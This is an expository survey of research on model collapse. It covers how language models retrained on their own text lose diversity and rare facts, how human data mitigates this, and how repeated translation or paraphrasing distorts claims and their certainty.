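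They did this with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations of about 5 million tokens each, using continuation, replacement and pure sampling. By generation 5, perplexity on human text was 2.13 times as high in Pythia's self-training loop as in its control, and 1.46 times as high in Gemma's.

The Pythia control's perplexity on human text rose from 23 to about 30, even though it trained on real text. The self-trained Pythia must have ended near 64, about 2.8 times its starting value, so comparing it with the starting model would have exaggerated the effect of synthetic text. The Gemma control improved, so the same comparison would have understated the effect for Gemma.

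Gemma's smaller gap does not prove that larger models are more resistant. Gupte and colleagues trained it with a lower learning rate and with less precise numbers, which can round very small weight changes to zero. They also ran each chain only once. They measured how well the models predict human text, but did not measure how varied the models' own writing was.

With this control, the damage still grew over the generations at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature was not the cause. *Break Step* similarly found that the text of five models kept changing when each text had its own seed, although phrase diversity stayed level. The text's perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large, rose by about 33% to 100% in three generations. Giving each text its own seed therefore stops the fast repetition, but the text still changes, more slowly.

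### Keeping old human text and adding new human text

Human text slows this change, and the simplest way to use it is never to discard the original collection. Gerstgrasser and colleagues drew attention to this rule in 2024 with their experiments on accumulation. The earlier example of estimating the average of a bell curve shows why it works. Suppose a pool starts with n human samples, each generation adds n synthetic ones, and each model estimates the average from the whole pool. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the pool, so half of its random error enters the new estimate. The second batch makes up a third, the third batch a quarter, and so on. The expected squared error, in units of the curve's variance, is

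(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

Under accumulation, the error is 1.56/n after ten synthetic rounds, compared with 11/n under replacement, and it never exceeds about 1.64/n. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues with proving that the error stays bounded under accumulation for both regression and bell curves.

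A bounded error can still be larger than the error from training on the original human data alone, which in this example is 1/n. He and colleagues report that Kazdan and colleagues later found that accumulation adds so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on the real data. He and colleagues explain that the synthetic samples cannot add information about the original distribution because they all derive from the same human samples. The proofs also apply only to fair samples from the model, so they do not cover sampling at a temperature below 1.

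He and colleagues instead studied a loop that receives new human data in every generation but keeps none of the old data, as might happen when privacy law requires a company to delete it. Each generation has n new human samples and m synthetic ones from the previous model. It combines their averages with a weight w:

estimate = w × (human average) + (1 − w) × (synthetic average)

The synthetic average has its own sampling error and also inherits the previous model's error. In units of the variance, the squared error E therefore changes as

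E(t) = w²/n + (1 − w)² × (1/m + E(t − 1))

With any weight above zero, each generation passes on only part of its predecessor's error, and E settles at a fixed value. With k = n/m, that value is lowest when

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

The table compares this best weight with simple pooling, which counts every sample equally. A model that used only the current generation's human data would have an error of 1.

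| Synthetic samples per human sample | Best weight for human data | Error with best weight | Error with simple pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When the amounts of new human data and synthetic data are equal, the best weight for the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Synthetic data help in this setting because they carry information from earlier human data that the developer no longer has. When most of the data are synthetic, simple pooling loses much of that benefit because it gives the new human data too little weight.

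The spread of the curve is closer to a measure of diversity, and estimating it requires giving human data a minimum weight. With 100 synthetic samples per generation, the error in the estimated spread grows without limit if the human weight is below about 1%. These results are for statistical models with few parameters, and He and colleagues tested them on simulated data and a table of real data. To apply the weights to a language model, a developer would also need to know which texts were synthetic.

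Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied the share of synthetic text used to train language models with 1 to 2 billion weights. In each generation, they added 4,000 texts, some synthetic and the rest newly sampled human tweets, to a growing pool, then trained a new base model on 4,000 texts drawn from it. Over 20 generations, quality and semantic diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added texts were synthetic. The loss of quality and diversity increased with the synthetic share up to about one half and then levelled off.

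That pattern may help explain why fresh human stories made so little difference in Guo, Shang and colleagues' experiment. About four fifths of each training set was synthetic, and the tweet experiment would predict almost the full loss at that level. However, the tweet results do not establish a synthetic share that is safe in general. When Kovač and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest losses occurred at intermediate shares.

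### The human text at the start of a chain

Among the other collections, the chains lost much of their quality and diversity with general tweets and one set of Reddit posts, but little with tweets by US senators and another set of Reddit posts. To find out which properties of the human text mattered, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 200 clusters each. They ran two chains on each cluster, one with a synthetic share of an eighth and one with a quarter, for 1,600 chains in total.

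For each cluster, they measured six properties of the human text and used regression to estimate how well each one predicted quality and semantic diversity when the other five stayed constant. A larger language model scored quality, and both outcomes were measured relative to their values in the first generation. The table shows the results for all the collections together.

| Property of the human text | Loss of semantic diversity | Loss of quality |
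|---|---|---|
| Higher lexical diversity | more | more |
| Higher quality | less | less |
| Higher semantic diversity | no clear effect | less |
| Embeddings closer to a single bell-shaped cloud | more | more |
| Longer texts | no clear effect | more |
| More positive tone | no clear effect | less |

Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor. It had a statistically significant effect 11 times across the combined analysis and the separate ones for each collection and synthetic share, and each time higher diversity predicted greater loss. This may be because a text with a varied vocabulary gives the model fewer examples of each word, as the calculations for rare words suggest. Kovač and colleagues linked a varied vocabulary to later losses of quality and range of meaning, but they did not use lexical diversity as an outcome, so their result does not show whether the vocabulary itself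 shrinks faster.

The researchers also used clusters that occurred naturally in the data rather than rewriting texts to change one property at a time. A cluster with a varied vocabulary may also differ from others in topic or style, which the six measures might not capture. Changing the wording of the same posts while keeping their content would test the explanation more directly.

Developers train large models on many kinds of text at once, so losses in one kind could spread to another. To test this, Kovač and colleagues combined the clusters into 200 mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, ran one chain on each, and had every model write all three kinds of text. Only 3 of the 21 significant effects were between different kinds of text, such as an effect of the tweets' properties on the quality of the generated Wikipedia paragraphs.

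Even those three may be due to chance. Of the 72 effects tested between different kinds of text, three or four would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold if none were real. By contrast, 18 of the 36 effects tested within the same kind of text were significant. This suggests that a model trained on a mixture can lose variety in its tweets while its encyclopedia paragraphs change little. The separation may be weaker outside the experiment, where prompts do not always specify the kind of text to write.

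### Several models in one loop

Kovač and colleagues picked one of four base models at random for each generation. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied loops in which several models write and train at the same time. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies wrote continuations with beam search. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the copies, and continued training each copy on its new portion.

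A single model predicted human text best at first, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four models had the lowest perplexity for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. The group of 16 started poorly because each model had seen little text, but it improved over time. When Hodel and West used a model with 350 million weights, the single model deteriorated more sharply and the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds. They extended the OPT-125M runs to 20 rounds, and the best number of models kept rising.

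Hodel and West propose that a model learns little from text that resembles its own, while text from a differently trained model can supply patterns it lacks. Their design also allows a simpler explanation, which is the amount of training. Each model in the group of 16 trained on about 50,000 tokens per round, compared with 800,000 for the single model. Because each model kept its weights from round to round, less training on flawed text could by itself mean less damage. After additional tests, Hodel and West concluded that the amount of training data cannot fully account for the difference, but it probably contributes.

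Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with human text reduced perplexity in every group. The single model benefited most, so the advantage of having several models shrank but did not disappear. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changed little, but a temperature of 2 clearly harmed the larger groups. The study measured how well each model predicted human text, not how varied the group's output was.

Models that train on one another's text may also become more alike, which would reduce the differences that Hodel and West consider useful. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed this mathematically. Their model extends the earlier mixing formula to a network. With the same symbols, the training data of model i are

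D_i(t) = (1 − λ_i) D_i(0) + λ_i Σ w_ij p_j(t)

Here D_i(0) is model i's source of human data, λ_i is its synthetic share, and w_ij is the fraction of its synthetic data that comes from model j. The sum runs over all models and may include model i itself.

Wei and colleagues proved that the network returns to a stable state after a small disturbance if the shares of synthetic data are low enough. The shares must be lower when the models react strongly to one another's output, because an error can pass from model to model and return to the first one amplified. They also showed that exchanging synthetic data makes the models more similar, even if each has a different source of human data. They tested the theory only on simple artificial data and small images, so nobody has confirmed its predictions for text.

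Some evidence suggests that chat models' answers converge when the models read and add to the same pool of text. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three models from different companies shared a pool that began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and added it to the pool. The distance between the models' average answers, measured with embeddings, fell from about 20 to about 5. By the end, nine tenths of the posts were synthetic, and the models gave nearly the same answer. Their weights never changed, so the convergence came from the posts in the prompts. Part of it may have arisen because the models read more posts in later rounds.

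## How factual knowledge is lost over generations

Real facts are hard to track through a self-training loop because a model may have learned them in pre-training, and nobody knows exactly how often they appear in its training text. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* avoids both problems by teaching a model facts about invented people. Over ten generations, the retrained models usually kept the common facts and lost most of the rarer ones. When the facts changed, some models kept giving the outdated answers.

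### Two thousand invented people

The experiment starts from a list of 2,000 made-up names, each assigned a home in one of 50 cities. A program turns the list into text using 16 sentence patterns, such as "X lives in Y" and "X took the train back to Y". It mentions each person with a frequency proportional to 1/r, where r is the person's rank in the list. The 200 most frequent people appear hundreds of times in a full training set, the next 800 a few times, and the last 1,000 about once. The top 200 receive about 72% of all mentions and the last 1,000 about 8%.

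In each generation, OPT-125M trains on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. A fixed share of the blocks is fresh text. The program writes this text from the current list, as a stand-in for human writing. The previous model generates the rest by pure sampling, without a prompt. To test a model, the study gives it four openings such as "X lives in" and averages each city's probability across them. The answer is correct if the right city has the highest average, so random guessing among the 50 cities would score 2%.

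Generation 0, which trained only on fresh text, answered correctly for 99% of the frequently mentioned people, 65% of the middle group and 31% of the rarely mentioned ones. Chains trained only on fresh text stayed at about 55% accuracy overall. Under restart, accuracy in generations 6 to 10 averaged 19% with 30% fresh text and 11% with 10% fresh text.

The study reports exact accuracy by frequency only for generation 0, but notes that accuracy on the frequent facts barely declined afterwards. If it stayed near 99%, those facts contributed about 10 percentage points to each of those averages. In that case, accuracy on the other 1,800 facts must have fallen from 46% to about 10% when 30% of the text was fresh, and to roughly the level of guessing when 10% was fresh.

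Models retain rare facts poorly because fresh text seldom mentions them. When a tenth of the text is fresh, a person who appears once in a full training set appears in fresh text only about every tenth generation. In between, a fact about that person survives only if the model's own text repeats it correctly. But even generation 0 gets most rare facts wrong, so many of its sentences about rarely mentioned people name the wrong city.

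Continuation preserved far more factual knowledge, with accuracy of 36% when 10% of the text was fresh, 65% at 30% and 81% at 50%. The last two figures exceed the 55% accuracy of the chains trained only on fresh text, because each generation added new facts to those already in the weights.

That advantage may not extend to facts from pre-training. The same study retrained OPT-125M on abstracts of papers that appeared after its pre-training, with 30% fresh text, and measured how well each model predicted rare words in human abstracts. Compared with chains that received only fresh text, the typical probability of a rare word was about 1.6 times lower under restart and 2.3 times lower under continuation, and it was still falling under continuation. Restart did better here because the base model had already learned something about these words in pre-training, but nothing about the invented names.

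### When the facts change

In another version of the experiment, each person moves to a different city with probability u between generations. The fresh text gives the new city, but the model's own text may still give the old one. A stale answer names a city where the person used to live. The table shows correct and stale answers as percentages of all 2,000 people, averaged over generations 6 to 10.

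| Fresh text | Weight rule | Nobody moves: correct | 10% move: correct / stale | 40% move: correct / stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | restart | 11 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 10 |
| 10% | continuation | 36 | 24 / 9 | 9 / 20 |
| 30% | restart | 19 | 18 / 3 | 12 / 8 |
| 30% | continuation | 65 | 50 / 8 | 28 / 21 |
| 50% | restart | 32 | 29 / 2 | 23 / 7 |
| 50% | continuation | 81 | 68 / 7 | 46 / 19 |

Chains with only fresh text stayed at 52% to 55% correct, with at most 3% stale answers.

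The study describes the process with two formulas:

q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) q(t)

z(t+1) = (1 − φ) σ (u q(t) + z(t))

Here q is the share of facts the model has right, and z is the share for which it gives a stale answer. Fresh text supplies a fact with probability φ, and the model's own text passes it on with probability σ. Suppose φ is 0.1 and σ is 0.8. If nobody moves, the model ends up with 36% of the facts right. If a fifth of the people move in each generation, it ends up with 24% right and 12% stale. The total is still 36% because, in these formulas, a move only turns correct answers into stale ones.

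The restart chains roughly followed this pattern. With 30% fresh text, correct and stale answers together made up 19% when nobody moved and 20% when 40% of people moved. The values of φ and σ measured in the chains without moves predicted the rates of correct and stale answers in the other chains, with average errors of 2.5 points or less for the middle and rare groups.

However, some of the stale answers are probably guesses that happened to match an earlier home. At a 40% rate of moving, the average person has had about three earlier homes by generation 8, so a random guess among 50 cities matches one of them about 6% of the time. The chains with only fresh text were wrong about nearly half the people, so guessing would account for their 3% rate of stale answers. It would also account for more than half of the stale answers under restart, but not for the 19% to 21% under continuation. Outdated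 facts in this experiment therefore seem to have survived mainly in inherited weights and less in the text.

Most wrong answers named a city where the person had never lived, not a previous city. With 30% fresh text, restart and a 40% rate of moving, this happened in 80% of cases. The test always takes the most probable city as the model's answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that has learned a false address from one that has learned no address.

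### Rogers' paradox

The study connects these results to a puzzle about human learning that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying someone else takes less effort than finding something out firsthand, so copying spreads. But copied knowledge goes out of date, and the more people copy, the fewer remain to notice that the world has changed. Copying stops spreading once it works no better than learning firsthand. At that point the population is, on average, no better off than if nobody had copied.

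The same reasoning applies to people who ask a language model. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it subtracts 0.3, so people who investigate end up with 0.7. If the model is right 90% of the time, asking it is worth 0.9, and people switch to asking. They then write down what the model told them, so less of the next model's training text comes from investigation, and its accuracy falls. People stop switching when accuracy reaches 70%, because asking is then worth no more than investigating. Everyone ends up with 0.7, as they did before the model existed.

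With u as the rate of change, c as the cost of finding out, and perfect copying, the share of text that must come from people who investigated is

f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

If 5% of facts change per generation and the effort of investigating a fact equals 30% of the benefit of knowing it (c = 0.3), investigating and copying are equally beneficial when about 12% of people investigate. If copying also loses facts, some people must keep investigating even if nothing changes.

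Easy checking can avoid the paradox. If checking the model's answer reduces a person's benefit by 0.05, and people investigate only when the answer is wrong, the average benefit settles at 0.93 instead of 0.70. The strict paradox also depends on investigation reducing everyone's benefit by the same amount. In a simulation where this reduction ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average benefit rose to 0.84, and the people with the largest reductions gained the most. These results come from equations and simulations, not from trained models or real users.

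### A stage of confident errors

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a model on real exam questions. They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, for 15 generations on 8,000 short passages from WikiText-2, the Wikipedia collection that Shumailov and colleagues also used. They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the human passages with the model's own continuations and trained each generation for half a pass over the data.

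They then asked 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The main prompt listed four possible answers without letters, so guessing would score about 25%. From the results they define three stages:

- **Knowledge preservation.** The model answers reliably and in the requested form.
- **Knowledge collapse.** The answers are still well formed and confident, but more of them are wrong.
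- **Instruction-following collapse.** Accuracy is 28% or lower, close to guessing, and the text becomes incoherent.

When 25% of the training data was synthetic, the model reached the stage of confident errors only in late generations. At 50%, it reached that stage around the middle of the run, and at 100% it reached it early and then became incoherent.

One US history question is about Spanish motives in the Americas. With a synthetic share of 25%, the starting model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. By generation 6 it answered, with a probability of 94%, that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and added that the text explicitly said so. With a share of 100%, generation 4 produced phrases such as "a brutal and brutal spectacle", and by generation 10 the output was repetitive gibberish. A reader could easily recognise the gibberish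 as a failure, but could not detect the error in the confident answer from its form alone.

Keisha and colleagues also tested whether training text on the exam's subject slows the loss. They selected Wikipedia passages related to world religions, repeated the retraining loop with them, and tested the models on the world religions questions. Accuracy fell by 0.00837 per generation with general text and by 0.00054 with the subject-specific text. Over 15 generations, those rates amount to losses of 12.6 and 0.8 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a 15-fold improvement.

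### How reliable the exam results are

A score of 45% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or five points. A loss of 12.6 points is large by this standard, but 0.8 points is less than one question. The 15-fold ratio is therefore almost meaningless. If the model trained on religious text had lost two questions instead, the ratio would have been about six, and if it had lost none, the ratio would have been infinite.

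Keisha and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two slopes. But their analysis has only one accuracy value per generation for each kind of text, which suggests they ran a single chain for each. Without repeated chains, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from chance. Their description of the religious text is also puzzling, because they kept the 100 best-matching passages, each about 64 tokens long, yet report training on 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens.

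The paper defines the synthetic share in two opposite ways. A share of 25% means that a quarter of the passages are synthetic in the main text, but that a quarter are human in one part of the appendix. The results fit the main text's definition, because under the appendix's definition a share of 100% would mean entirely human text, which should not turn a model's output into gibberish. The comparison of slopes appears to use a share of 50%, where the two definitions agree.

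In the example about Spanish motives, generation 0 is the unmodified model, so it should give the same answer in all three conditions. But the published table shows it answering correctly for shares of 25% and 50% and wrongly for 100%. The question also comes with a historical passage that supports the correct answer, so a wrong answer may reflect poorer reading comprehension rather than a lost fact.

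The stage of confident errors is still plausible, since text can be fluent but inaccurate. The experiment does not establish when this stage begins or how much of it is due to synthetic text.

### Synthetic text or ordinary forgetting

Keisha and colleagues did not run a chain on human text alone, so their results include any damage from repeated fine-tuning itself, which can be large. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it could already supply and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts that it had reliably supplied before peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not decline this way when they trained it only on familiar facts.

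The new facts did the most harm when they resembled facts the model already knew. After the model learned the locations of invented cities with realistic names, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning up to a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting. This is a concern for models retrained on their own text, because the false claims in such text usually involve realistic names.

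Perplexity can improve even as a model forgets facts. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three models on recent versions of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity fell steadily while recall of the articles' facts rose and fell. In the longest run, a model with one billion weights made 100 passes over 100 articles. Its recall peaked at 37% to 38% within the first five passes, then dropped to between 20% and 23%. Its accuracy on unrelated tests fell from 50% to below 30%. The experiments did not deliberately use synthetic text.

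A control chain like the one Gupte and colleagues ran can separate such forgetting from the effect of synthetic text. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on 5,000 medical questions, each with a passage from the research literature. In one chain, every later generation trained on its predecessor's answers, while in the control chain every generation trained again on the original human answers. Both chains used continuation. The table shows the changes from generation 0 to generation 3, in percentage points except in the last row.

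| Measure | 0.5 billion, own answers | 0.5 billion, human answers | 3 billion, own answers | 3 billion, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human answer on diseases | −10.1 | −0.9 | −13.4 | +1.0 |
| Agreement with the human answer on chemicals | −8.6 | +3.4 | −9.8 | +3.3 |
| Disease and chemical names that occur in the passage | −16.5 | +5.4 | −24.1 | +8.6 |
| Answer length, in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

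Here, nearly all the decline came from training on the models' own answers. The larger model declined more and wrote much longer answers, which mentioned more diseases and chemicals that were not in the passage.

These measures compare names rather than claims. An answer can name the right disease but say something false about it, and a name that is missing from the passage may still be correct. The models also received the passage as input, so the test measures how closely they followed a source, not how much knowledge they had stored. Bhandari and Lingthep used greedy decoding and barred each answer from repeating any three-word sequence. This rule may have caused the longer answers to include new names.

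Model-written text can also help prevent forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model write text resembling its pre-training data, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text while fine-tuning it on something new. This protected old abilities about as well as using real pre-training text. When they taught a chat model to write hardware code this way, its scores on three tests of general and scientific knowledge hardly fell.

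A typical self-training loop trains the model only on the tokens sampled in the synthetic text. Marek and colleagues instead trained it to match the earlier model's probabilities for every possible next token, so an unlikely token could keep its probability even if it never appeared in the sample. Kaplan and colleagues used a related method, which reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. The model's capacity still limits both methods. Marek and colleagues found that small models with very long pre-training could not learn new material without losing some of the old.

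Both methods preserve the earlier model's predictions, including its errors. Training on a model's own text can also strengthen an error. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) measured how much models' recall of their own false statements changed after training. Recall rose by 4.83 points when training had rewarded the answers containing the false statements, and by 0.17 points for false statements that received no reward.

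### Erased facts and facts that are harder to retrieve

A wrong answer does not prove that a fact is no longer stored in the model's weights. One of Keisha and colleagues' religion questions asks what mudras are in Buddhist art. In the chain with general text, the model answered "religious clothing" in generation 2, gave the correct answer, hand gestures, in generations 4 to 8, and was wrong again from generation 10. The model may have guessed correctly among the four options, or it may have stored the fact throughout and retrieved it only some of the time.

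The wording of the prompt also affected how soon performance collapsed. With a synthetic share of 50%, performance on the US history questions collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, and by generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the chart shows no accuracy above about 35%, whereas the statistical analysis gives averages of 41% to 72%.

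In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether it could retrieve them. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where a band played its first concert and which band played its first concert at that venue.

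GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to retrieve about a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It retrieved 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. When models could reason before answering, they retrieved 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed when answering immediately. The storage test can overestimate how much a model has stored, since a long passage can help it guess.

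Gemma 3 1B, the small model that Keisha and colleagues retrained, had not stored 85% of these facts. A wrong answer from a small model therefore often means that it never stored the fact. A large model stores far more facts than it readily retrieves, so retraining could lower its scores by disturbing retrieval even if most facts remain in its weights.

Training a language model on new facts can leave it unable to answer questions about earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model twenty invented facts, one after another. In one condition, they repeated each fact in two fixed formats. At the end, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts. Yet for facts on which it failed every question, the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69%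 of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. In 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later.

O'Neill and colleagues caution that a sentence can remain likely under the model even if the fact in it can no longer be recovered as an answer. They did not show that the answers could be extracted from the model. The training also damaged the model more generally, and in the condition with more varied examples, its average score on unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%.

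In a self-training loop, the importance of the distinction between storing a fact and retrieving it depends on which weights each new model starts from. Under continuation, each model starts from its predecessor's weights, so it inherits facts that were stored there but missing from the predecessor's output, and later training may make them retrievable again. Under restart, each model starts from the base model, so such a fact is lost unless the base model or older text contains it. None of the loop experiments measured storage and retrieval separately. The study of invented people could do so by recording the probability of the correct city even when another city ranks first.

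The twenty-fact experiment also suggests how a loss of diversity could lead to a loss of facts. When O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact through 24 varied examples rather than repeated statements, accuracy on the earlier facts was 46% instead of 1%. In a further test, using varied text in the later training raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while the way the model had first learned that fact had no clear effect. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the gap. If variety itself is the cause, retraining a model on its own increasingly uniform text could make older facts harder to retrieve, even when the text never contradicts them.

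## How false statements change when models rewrite earlier model text

A model can repeat another model's false statement without training on it, if the statement is in the text it reads. Text in a prompt influences only the answers that follow it, and only until someone deletes it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a conversation about code. A user asked for a program based on one method of analysing data, then asked the model to use another method instead. The model copied a setting from its first program that caused a bug in the second, but it wrote correct code when its earlier answer was left out of the conversation.

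Unlike rewriting a false statement, training on one changes the model's weights and can affect its answers to any later prompt. The two processes are connected when a developer collects rewritten text for training. Experiments on repeated rewriting therefore show what a later training set might contain, but not what a model would learn from it.

### A hundred rounds of translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the English text produced by the previous one. The collection of texts had 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news.

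One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation went to a small car. The number stayed the same throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. The model had no access to the original in later rounds, so it could not use it to correct the mistake.

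Mohamed and colleagues measured factual accuracy with FActScore, the share of a text's claims that a reference supports. A judge model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splits the text into small separate claims and checks each one against the reference. The researchers used the original text as the reference and assumed it was true, so the score measures faithfulness to that text, and a translation that corrected an error in it would score lower. In its standard form, the score also does not penalize omissions, so a text that drops half the facts and keeps the rest intact still scores 1.

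The table shows the average change in the score for the news articles, by the language between the two English versions.

| Model | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

These averages can be used to rank the languages, but they cannot be steady losses per round, because a score of 1 falling by 0.038 per round would reach zero after 27 rounds. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models distort more when they have seen less of a language in training. They had also expected similarity to English to matter, and the results fit both explanations. The alphabet alone does not explain the differences, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and still lost more than Chinese with Mistral.

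Much of the loss can come early. In one set of chains, the text passed through both French and Thai in each round, and the software picked Llama or Mistral at random for each translation. Only 6.3% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-round figure to 5.4%, but those rounds contained five translations instead of three, so the drop may come from the extra translations rather than the greater variety of languages.

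In tests with Llama on 30 news articles, accuracy fell less when a stricter prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, or when the temperature was low. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Accuracy also declined when models rephrased English texts without translating them, and it declined fastest when three different models took turns.

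### Where chains of rewriting settle

In the earlier paper *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether such chains converge to the same result regardless of the starting text. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps with six models. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step, the researchers measured toxicity (rude or hostile language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

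They borrowed the idea of an attractor from research on human culture, where it means a form towards which retellings drift from many starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = a + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value towards a/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, suppose a is 0.3 and s is 0.25. The attractor is then at 0.4, and a gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0.1 after one chain and about 0.33 after a second.

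Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every property, task and model. This is somewhat expected, because the scales have fixed ends and a slope above 1 would soon push texts past them. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, at values close to zero, and attractors were stronger for open-ended tasks than for rephrasing. The study did not measure truth, so it does not show whether chains converge on true or false claims.

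A sentence can also settle into a repeating cycle when a model keeps rephrasing it. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly rephrased "We begin with a prologue" with greedy decoding. The output soon alternated between two sentences, one about "the story" and one about "the narrative". The word "we" disappeared in the first round and never returned. But with GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7, 66% to 76% of rephrasing chains were still producing new sentences between rounds 451 and 500.

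This probably explains why a low temperature helped preserve facts in the translation chains. Each new sentence can introduce an error, but once a chain starts repeating the same text, its claims stop changing. Any errors it made before then also remain.

### From "may" to "is"

A rewrite can keep the subject of a claim but change how confidently the text states it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that correctly listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A Qwen model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause, which the evidence did not support.

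Five models paraphrased or rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgments matched the average opinion of human readers better than a typical individual reader's did, though the readers agreed only weakly with one another.

Models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased, and of up to 75% of the sentences they rewrote in newspaper style. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When the models paraphrased their own output up to five times, the scientific sentences changed little after the first round, but the increases in certainty accumulated in the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one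 round and 40% after five.

The remedies for lost facts worked less well for changes in certainty. Greedy decoding made these changes more frequent, and most of them increased certainty, so a low temperature may keep a claim's details while removing hedges such as "may". Instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the level of certainty reduced the share of newspaper rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the average looked balanced although many individual sentences were still wrong.

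### Repeating a claim without endorsing it

A text can also pass on a false claim without asserting it. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but a report wrongly gives the year as 1936. Four articles might treat the false date as follows.

| Article | False claim present | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1936." | yes | yes | no |
| "Some say the bridge opened in 1936, others in 1931." | yes | no | no |
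| "The bridge did not open in 1936, as some say, but in 1931." | yes | no | yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | no | no | no |

A test that counts only endorsements scores the last three articles the same. But a model that reads the second article can write "according to some accounts, the bridge opened in 1936", and the next writer can then repeat that date. The fourth article contains no false date to repeat.

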